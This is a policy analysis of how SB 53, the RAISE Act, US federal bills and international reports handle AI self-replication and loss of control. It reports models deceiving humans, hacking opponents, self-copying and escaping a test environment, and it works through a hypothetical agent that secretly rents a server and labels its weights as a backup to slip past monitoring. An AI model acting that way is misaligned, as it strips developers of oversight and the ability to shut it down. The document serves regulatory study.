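Some cases of self-replication count as evading control. An agent that secretly rents a server and starts a copy there has evaded control, at least until somebody finds the copy, but an agent that copies itself because an engineer asked it to has not. Unauthorised copies on the developer's own computers are a less clear case. The developer can switch them off as soon as it notices them, so the answer probably depends on whether the agent hid them or got around a limit meant to prevent them.

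The phrase "developer *or* user" also matters, because evading either one's control is enough. A criminal customer could tell a model to break out of its developer's restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. The model would be obeying its user, but on a plain reading it would still be evading its developer's control. The phrase is harder to apply to models whose weights anyone can download. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill, notes that such models are not under the developer's control and that the developer can't fully shut them down. A model can hardly evade control that its developer has already given up, so only the user's control is left to evade.

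Some evidence suggests that legislators had copying in mind. In a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave examples of AI models showing "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". In one experiment, a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for the new version. In the other examples, which involved no copying, GPT-4 pretended to be a vision-impaired human so that a worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and models losing at chess hacked their opponent. These examples suggest that the committee saw copying as one of several ways to evade oversight. Committee analyses don't bind courts, but California judges consult them when a law's wording is unclear.

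The EU Code reflects a similar view, but it names self-replication, so signatories have to consider it. A developer covered by SB 53 has to work out for itself that copying might be relevant.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

SB 53 separately lists four kinds of "critical safety incidents" that every frontier developer, large or small, must report. The legislature narrowed three of them between July and September 2025.

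| Incident | Conditions in the final law | Conditions in the July 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights | Results in death or bodily injury | None |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The harm has happened | The same |
| Loss of control of a model | Causes death or bodily injury | Causes death, bodily injury or damage to property |
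| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Happens outside such an evaluation |

An injury to one person, even a minor one, is enough for exfiltration or loss of control, but property damage alone is not. If an escaped model stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the theft would fit neither category. It might not count as harm from a catastrophic risk either, because the definition's threshold for property loss is $1 billion. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, though one could argue that it can partly materialise, so that smaller harms count too.

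Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. The exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, so deception during a test of something else, such as hacking ability, might not be exempt. This became relevant when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

The law uses "loss of control" in this list and "evading the control" in the definition of catastrophic risk, but defines neither phrase. A developer could lose control without any evasion, for example if staff locked themselves out of their own system.

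A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's similar bill allowed 72 hours. The Californian report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

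If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and every type except deception requires harm to have already happened, which limits the rule's use as an early warning. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. That example doesn't fit the final text well, because if nobody has used the weapon yet, there may be no critical safety incident to report.

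The same problem can delay the 15-day reporting deadline. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 January that its model has copied itself to an outside machine without deceiving anyone, and the copy first injures somebody on 1 March. The escape only becomes a critical safety incident on 1 March, so the report is due by 16 March, more than ten weeks after the developer learned of the escape.

### How the wording changed

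SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. An early draft of SB 1047 listed "hazardous capabilities". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, one of these was a model's ability to autonomously cause at least $500 million of damage through conduct that would be criminal if a human did it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August 2024, had no separate category for evading control in its list of catastrophic harms. It addressed control in its list of reportable incidents instead. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General if a model acted autonomously "other than at the request of a user", if its weights escaped, or if the controls on it failed critically. They would have had to report such an event even if nobody had been hurt, but only if it demonstrably increased the risk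 of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 also dealt with copies more directly. The bill required developers, before training a model, to be able to fully shut down the model and its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies. This applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it didn't cover escaped ones. The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to be able to shut down their customers' models, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model. Running a copy takes far less, so an escaped model could probably have rented a server without triggering this rule.

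Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He then set up a working group of experts, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on that report.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's *capacity* to do any of four things, one of which was evading control. The committee's July analysis includes amendments, which Wiener had accepted, that would have required developers to publish the thresholds they used to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous capability, how they would test for it, and what they would do at each threshold. Developers would also have had to report to the Attorney General the first time a model crossed a threshold.

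This would have restored, by law, something like the early warnings that the leading developers had just removed from their own policies. The new warning would have concerned a model's capacity to evade control. Each developer would still have chosen the level that triggered it, but would have had to disclose when its model reached that level.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that the evasion of human control was a "highly abstract" risk. It argued that without clear technical criteria, companies might face liability for what a model could do rather than what it had done. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill used three overlapping terms (catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability) when fewer would be enough. They also thought it contradictory to count harm from a "single incident" together with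 harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

By September, the legislature had met several of these objections. It merged dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law now refers to a model *doing* certain things in an incident. It dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have settled the case of the 10,000 thefts. It also removed the duty to report a model's first crossing of a threshold, along with disclosures about how the developer tested for models evading control and whether it could promptly shut down the copies it owned and controlled. Finally, it limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm.

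The amendments barely changed the phrase about control, apart from replacing "large developer" with "frontier developer". It remained as vague as before, but less depended on it.

There is a reasonable case for the narrowing, because a company that had to report every unauthorised access to its weights might send the state many trivial reports, such as of an employee opening the wrong folder. Requiring an injury avoids this, but it also excludes serious near misses. The working group had pointed out that governments learn from near-miss reports in other fields, and the legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should help the state respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. SB 1047's test of a demonstrable increase in risk would have excluded most trivial incidents without waiting for someone to get hurt.

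### The duties that depend on the definition

The developer's main duty is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, securing unreleased weights, and responding to critical safety incidents.

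SB 53 may not require a developer to set a threshold for evading control. A complete set of thresholds ought to include one, since evading control is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. But the law requires developers only to describe their approach, and the committee wrote that the bill does not prescribe particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could probably write that it has no such threshold and explain why. It couldn't ignore the subject, because the tenth item on the list is catastrophic risk from internal use, explicitly including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

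The item on securing weights is less clear, because it covers unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties" and a model moving its own weights may or may not count as a party. The EU Code avoids this problem by classing self-exfiltration as an insider threat.

Under SB 53, a large developer violates state law if it breaks any promise it puts in its frontier AI framework, whereas breaking one in a purely voluntary safety framework might embarrass the company. The developer can still change the promise. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore delete a replication threshold from this framework without anyone's permission, but it would have to publicly explain why.

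SB 53 may still discourage some changes, because it makes it harder for companies to cut back their safety programmes quietly, though it doesn't remove the incentive to do so. Anthropic supported the bill partly on the ground that, without it, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back these programmes to compete.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow.

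Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These assessments matter for evading control because a model could escape long before its release. The July version of the bill would have made them public, but the final law keeps them confidential.

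SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A company that publicly denied a known escape could break the law if the escape was relevant to catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

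The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In July the maximum had been $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that created a serious danger. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty provision doesn't mention them, so they face no civil penalty under this part of the law if they fail to report. Unlike SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

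### A copy on a rented server

Suppose a large frontier developer is using an unreleased model as a coding agent. The agent rents a server, copies its weights to it and starts a second copy of itself, though nobody asked it to. Two days later an engineer notices the bill, and the hosting company wipes the machine. The copy has done nothing, nobody else has obtained the weights, and nobody is hurt.

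The agent replicated itself, and for two days the copy evaded its developer's control in the ordinary sense. Whether the developer has to report this depends on whether it fits one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

The agent exfiltrated the weights without authorisation, but this doesn't count because it caused no death or injury. Under the July version of the bill it would have counted, and the developer would have had 15 days to report it. No catastrophic risk has materialised, since there has been no harm. The developer arguably lost control of the copy for two days, but that doesn't count either, because nobody was injured.

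The remaining question is whether the agent used deception. If it copied its weights over an open connection that nobody was watching, it didn't deceive anyone, and the developer has nothing to report. If it labelled the files as a routine backup so that the monitoring software would ignore them, it probably did use a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring, and did so outside any evaluation. The developer would then have to decide whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It might, because the model has shown that it can escape without anyone noticing at first, and that it will do so unprompted. But the developer could point out that its staff found the copy within two days and that the copy did no harm. The law also doesn't specify what the increase is relative to, so a developer that had already rated the risk as high might argue that nothing had changed.

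A developer might therefore have to report a hidden escape but not an open one, even if the copies are equally dangerous. The distinction makes some sense, because deception is a sign that the developer's other safety tests may be unreliable too. But the state would presumably also want to know if an agent can escape through an unguarded connection.

The state might still find out in other ways. If the developer assesses what the escape implies for its internal use of the model, it must include that assessment in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, possibly three months later. If the escape happened because staff had not applied a safeguard the developer promised in its framework, the developer has broken the law even if no one was hurt.

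An employee could also go to the Attorney General. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules, or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes exfiltration that only damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't widen what the developer has to report.

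Under the EU Code, the five-day deadline would apply to the same escape if it counted as a serious incident, which is doubtful when nobody is harmed. Even if it were only a near miss, the developer might have to update its report to the AI Office.

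## Which other government texts name these risks?

Many government texts outside the EU and California refer to humans losing control of a model, but fewer mention self-replication. New York's law, like California's, covers only evading control and loss of control. Self-replication appears in a US Senate bill that hasn't passed, in Chinese guidance and in a research agenda from Singapore, none of which binds developers. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report on self-replication, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

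### New York and other states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes for lawmakers to pass later. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced nearly the whole text. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

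The December version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer to describe how it would test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Evading control did not itself count as critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

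The December version also gave developers 72 hours to report an "escape of the model weights", or a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. As in California's vetoed SB 1047, an event could be reportable without hurting anyone, but it had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The December version barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

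The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither the ban nor the specific requirement to describe tests for evading control. Lawmakers adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the phrase about evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two definitions "identical". Lawmakers also copied California's list of critical safety incidents, which counts escaped weights and loss of control only if they cause injury.

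The amendment added evading control to the definition of catastrophe, but it also made developers less likely to have to report such evasion. Under the December version, a developer whose agent copied itself to a rented server for two days without hurting anyone would probably have had to report it, since an unprompted escape is fairly good evidence of increased risk. Under the amended Act, as in California, the developer would probably not have to report the escape unless the agent had used deception.

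New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Its reporting deadline is shorter, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and lawmakers specifically allowed it to consider additional reporting requirements. The office might be able to ask for reports of harmless escapes without a new law, though a developer could object that the legislature deliberately left them out.

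Loss of control doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the Act. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, published by the New York State Senate, includes a warning from the International AI Safety Report about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". But its examples of the severe risks the Act addresses are bioweapons and automated crime.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the other states. It compares six state bills with the EU Code, the commitments companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. All six bills cover weapons of mass destruction, as well as serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model with little human control. California's SB 53 was the first to add loss of control as a risk, followed by Massachusetts S. 2630, Illinois S.B. 315 and the amended RAISE Act. By June 2026 Illinois had approved its bill,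 which also requires outside evaluation, while the Massachusetts bill was still pending.

Michigan's H.B. 4668 is also pending, but CSIS does not include it among the bills that cover loss of control. CSIS also leaves out SB 1047 and the December version of RAISE, which is right based only on their definitions of catastrophe. But both bills addressed control elsewhere, mainly in their lists of reportable incidents, and in that respect they were stricter than the laws that replaced them.

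### Congress

On 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test the most advanced models. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to summarise the test results, including those on "self-replication capabilities".

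This bill would place stricter requirements on developers than the state laws do. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over the code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that had cooperated could still release a model even if the department found that it copies itself easily. At least at this stage, the senators only want the government to find out about self-replication.

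The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" does not list self-replication, but it has seven alternatives and is extremely broad. A model meets it by behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming", with no minimum level of harm, so a customer service bot that offers a refund against its operator's instructions would arguably qualify. An unauthorised copy would also qualify, because the model would be operating beyond the scope its operators intended. A copy that an engineer had asked for would not qualify, although the department would still have to give Congress its test results on the model's ability to replicate.

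PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill as still in committee.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, so its definitions could have displaced those of California and New York. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states.

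The draft was broader than the state laws in two respects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A catastrophe didn't have to arise from a single incident, which would make it easier to cover an escaped model whose copies each do a little damage. An event could also count as a critical safety incident even if it harmed no one. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

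On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill based on this work, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies "loss of control of such model" and exfiltration of the weights as critical safety incidents, even if no one is injured. The sponsors also restored deception to the list.

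The copy on the rented server would therefore count as an incident under the FRONTIER Act, whether or not the agent had hidden what it was doing. California's legislature had close to the same rule in its own bill in July 2025 but later removed it. The June draft already had no harm requirement, so the broader wording can't be explained by the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test, which happened in the same month that the FRONTIER Act appeared.

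The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act will both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

### The White House

The revocation of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the clearest case of a government removing the language. The order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Until official testing guidance was ready, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could replicate itself or spread. The order's definition of the models it covered also listed evading human control through deception as an example of a dangerous capability.

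Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Mondaq (2026) notes. This was three months after Anthropic had turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint and two weeks before Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level. For a short period, the US executive and the leading developers were both removing or weakening provisions on these risks. But Trump revoked the whole order as part of a broader turn against AI regulation, so the decision is weak evidence of what his administration thought of self-replication in particular. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations now appears in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

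Trump's order on access to frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, does not name self-replication or evasion of control. It directs the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". That benchmark determines which models the order covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers of those models may choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) also describes the order as focused on cyber risks.

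A model that was good at renting servers and starting copies of itself, but poor at hacking, would fall outside this benchmark. The two abilities will often go together, since a model that can break into servers has more places to put its copies. The administration's position is now close to OpenAI's, except that OpenAI kept replication without hacking as a research topic.

### China and Singapore

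China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that future systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and compete with humans for control. The 2024 version contained a similar warning. Version 2.0 also makes preventing loss of control one of its general principles. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

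The Singaporean text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has even less legal force and describes itself as "not a policy document". Casper and Mindermann (2026) were lead writers for the meeting behind it, which Singapore organised in May 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its section on assessing loss-of-control risk, the text recommends tracking "precursor capabilities", including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. It concludes that experiments so far have given early evidence about these separate capabilities, but no evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

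They were more worried about people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. They cited projects in which agents had already earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. They also reported credible fears among scientists that some systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The developers' old idea of ARA included earning money to stay online.

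The Consensus also calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" for capabilities that undermine human control, which sound much like the thresholds that developers had removed. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed as individuals, without committing their companies.

| Text | Relevant wording | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-replication** | | | |
| Executive Order 14110 | Self-replication; evasion of human control | Binding | Revoked January 2025 |
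| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "Self-replication capabilities"; "loss-of-control scenario" | Binding if passed | In committee |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Self-replication; loss of control | Guidance | Published September 2025 |
| Singapore Consensus | "Autonomous replication"; "loss of control" | None | Published July 2026 |
| **Loss or evasion of control only** | | | |
| RAISE Act, as signed | "Evade the control"; "escape of the model weights" | Binding | Replaced March 2026 |
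| RAISE Act, as amended | "Evading the control"; "loss of control" | Binding | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Loss of control, according to CSIS | Binding | Approved by June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Loss of control, according to CSIS | Binding if passed | Pending in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | "Loss of control" | Binding if passed | Introduced July 2026 |
| **Neither** | | | |
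| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None, according to CSIS | Binding if passed | Pending in June 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Voluntary for developers | In force |

Apart from the revoked order, the texts that mention self-replication are either non-binding or not yet law. The EU's recital is also non-binding, and its Code is voluntary.

### How independent are these texts?

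Several US states have adopted almost the same language on control, but their legislatures may not have concluded independently that models might escape. CSIS found that the American and European texts developed together and involved many of the same people and companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report on which SB 53 is based. State lawmakers also coordinated with each other.

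CSIS also suggests a "lock-in effect". Once California had passed a version of SB 53 that industry could accept, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. The phrase about evading control probably spread with the rest of the bill, so its appearance in New York's amended law is weak evidence of what legislators there thought about the risk. The Chinese framework and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill are better evidence that the concern is widespread, because their wording doesn't follow California's. But Chinese and Western scientists meet regularly at events like the one in Singapore, so none of these texts is fully independent of the others.

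CSIS concludes that governments increasingly agree on how to regulate the most advanced models but not on which companies, models and harms to cover. The common measures are a published safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and transparency. CSIS recommends that Congress build on the state laws, though it admits that the agreed measures are a minimum common denominator.

The provision that dealt most directly with copies was SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model and its copies. It lost support even as more states named loss of control as a risk. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it, and CSIS reports that EU lawmakers never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

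### What counts as loss of control?

Texts that use the phrase "loss of control" don't necessarily mean the same thing by it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed definitions in laws, policy reports and academic papers and found no common one. The definitions differ on whether the AI must be smarter than humans or only sufficiently capable, whether they refer to control or oversight, and whether people could regain control afterwards. The EU Code doesn't imply that the loss is permanent, but the Singapore Consensus defines it as having "no clear path to regaining control".

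These definitions would lead to different conclusions about the agent on the rented server. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, the agent causes a loss-of-control scenario as soon as it exceeds what its operators intended. Under the EU Code's definition, the developer has arguably lost control of the copy for the two days when the developer can't shut it down. Under the Singaporean definition, the developer hasn't lost control, because an engineer only had to notice the bill and the hosting company could wipe the machine. California and New York use the phrase without defining it, so a developer there would have to guess whether it applies.

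Stix and colleagues worry that people may stop taking the term "loss of control" seriously if officials apply it to every malfunction, but also that officials may miss real early warnings without a usable definition. They propose sorting events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The escape to the rented server would be a deviation at most, though the same agent might do far worse if nobody noticed the bill.

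Their practical advice doesn't depend on measuring self-replication. They think researchers understand too little about how models' capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so they recommend focusing on where people use a model, its tools and its permissions. For a coding agent, a company would ask whether the agent needs to rent servers or read its own weight files. If it doesn't, the company can remove that access without first determining whether the model could make a working copy of itself.

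## What does the International AI Safety Report say, and what do tests of self-replication show?

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is the closest thing governments have to a shared answer on whether AI systems could escape human control. It is a non-binding review of the science and makes no policy recommendations. The Safety Report lists replication among several abilities that could together let a system escape control, and in February 2026 it concluded that no current system was good enough at them. In simplified tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models got much better at the separate steps of replication between 2023 and 2025. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have announced that some systems already replicate. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups tested different things.

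### A review with no legal force

World leaders asked for the Safety Report at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed that autumn, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped draft the EU Code, chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contribute.

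An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China, India and the UK among the countries on the panel, but not the United States.

This backing is limited, because panel members give only technical feedback and neither they nor the writers endorse any particular regulation. The writers have full discretion over the text, which doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government, or even of Bengio. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition.

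The Safety Report still shapes regulation, partly through its wording. The Singapore Consensus describes loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The same edition describes deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and the EU Code defined it in almost the same words six months later. The Code may have taken its definition from the Safety Report, or both may have taken it from earlier research. New York's senate quoted the Safety Report when it announced the RAISE Act.

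The Safety Report also shares people with the regulations. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the expert report behind California's SB 53, is in the writing group for the 2026 edition. Charlotte Stix, who also helped write that edition, and her colleagues link SB 53's provision on loss of control to a mention of the subject in the Californian report. A legislator who cites the Safety Report in support of the EU Code or SB 53 is therefore citing a source that is only partly independent of them.

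Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for conclusive data. A regular summary of what scientists know, like the International AI Safety Report, doesn't remove the dilemma, but officials can cite it when they act before the evidence is complete.

### What the editions mean by loss of control

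The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 defined a loss of control scenario as one in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and there is no clear way to regain control. The February 2026 edition kept the first condition but instead of the second required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The newer wording covers some cases that the older one might have missed. Suppose thousands of copies of a model are running in commercial data centres, and the only sure way to remove them is to shut the data centres down for a week. The path to regaining control is clear but ruinously expensive. The 2026 definition probably excludes a case in which engineers spend a day with no idea how to stop a model and then find an easy way. Copying matters under both definitions because it makes control harder to regain, since ten thousand copies on unknown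 machines are much harder to delete than ten on known ones.

Both definitions are much stricter than the EU Code's, which doesn't require the loss of control to be lasting or hard to reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) shows the Code's wording alongside the Safety Report's. The Safety Report's definition also requires that nobody controls the system. If criminals steal a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer can't shut that copy down, but the criminals can, so this isn't loss of control in the Safety Report's sense.

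The strictness is useful for some purposes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the 2026 definition because that definition excludes everything short of catastrophe. The paper also bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". But an incident law that used this definition would give almost no early warning, because by the time an event qualified it would be too late to do much about it.

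| Edition | Loss of control | Replication | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | One of ten relevant capabilities | Opinions range from implausible to likely |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | No new scenario definition; concern about models that recognise tests | Not discussed | Significant uncertainty |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Covers safeguards and company policies instead | Not discussed | Not assessed |
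| February 2026 | Outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to regain | One of seven relevant capabilities, plus a passage on persistence | Opinions range from implausible to likely enough to merit attention |

The two updates leave replication out of their main text. In *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) were more concerned that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes every other test less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and companies' safety frameworks, but not the replication thresholds that had disappeared from some of those frameworks.

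In both full editions, replication appears in a table of capabilities that could help a system undermine control. The 2025 table has ten entries, including autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), AI development and offensive cyber capabilities. The 2026 table has seven, and it keeps ARA but omits AI development and offensive cyber capabilities, the reverse of what the developers did in their own frameworks. I wouldn't read too much into this, since the writers call the newer table a selection and cover hacking and AI research elsewhere. But they evidently still thought replication mattered.

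Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers had added sections to their frameworks in 2025 on subjects including ARA, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a source. That is true only in a limited sense, because OpenAI's new heading for ARA was a research category. Their table of the risks each framework covers lists OpenAI's three tracked categories but not ARA.

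### How likely do the experts think it is?

No edition gives a probability for loss of control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the likelihood of extreme control failures as "highly contentious". The January 2025 edition describes some experts as considering loss of control implausible, some as considering it likely, and others as considering it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition describes two groups, one that considers it implausible and one that considers it likely enough to merit attention given its potential severity.

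Some sceptics described in the 2026 edition think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their opponents expect abilities to keep improving, and worry that competition will push companies to deploy agents with broad access before anyone has shown that the safeguards work. So the two sides disagree much more about the future than about existing models.

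In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* recorded that experts agreed existing AI systems posed no meaningful risk of actively undermining control. It also noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without bringing down the internet. That is a good reason not to equate replication with catastrophe, even when nobody can recall the copies. The comparison has limits, though, because an ordinary virus can't write itself a new way into a system when someone blocks the old one.

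In the more detailed 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control requires a system that has the necessary abilities, is inclined to use them harmfully, and works somewhere that gives it the opportunity. They put replication under "persistence", a system's ability to keep running when people try to shut it down. They wrote that models couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks, and that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence remained large.

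The International AI Safety Report also says that agents couldn't yet work by themselves for long enough to cause loss of control, but that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Such judgements go out of date quickly. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI got out of a supposedly secure environment and attacked another company in July 2026, five months after the report was published.

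Bengio's statements have become more urgent than the report he oversees. At its February launch, he told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*). In September, speaking for himself, he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and tried to avoid detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also co-chairs a separate UN scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, he said science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it improves (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

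### Breaking replication into steps

The most detailed public evidence on replication comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations that the institute introduced in 2025. (Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) The institute asked what a model would have to do to spread across the internet by itself, and split the answer into four abilities:

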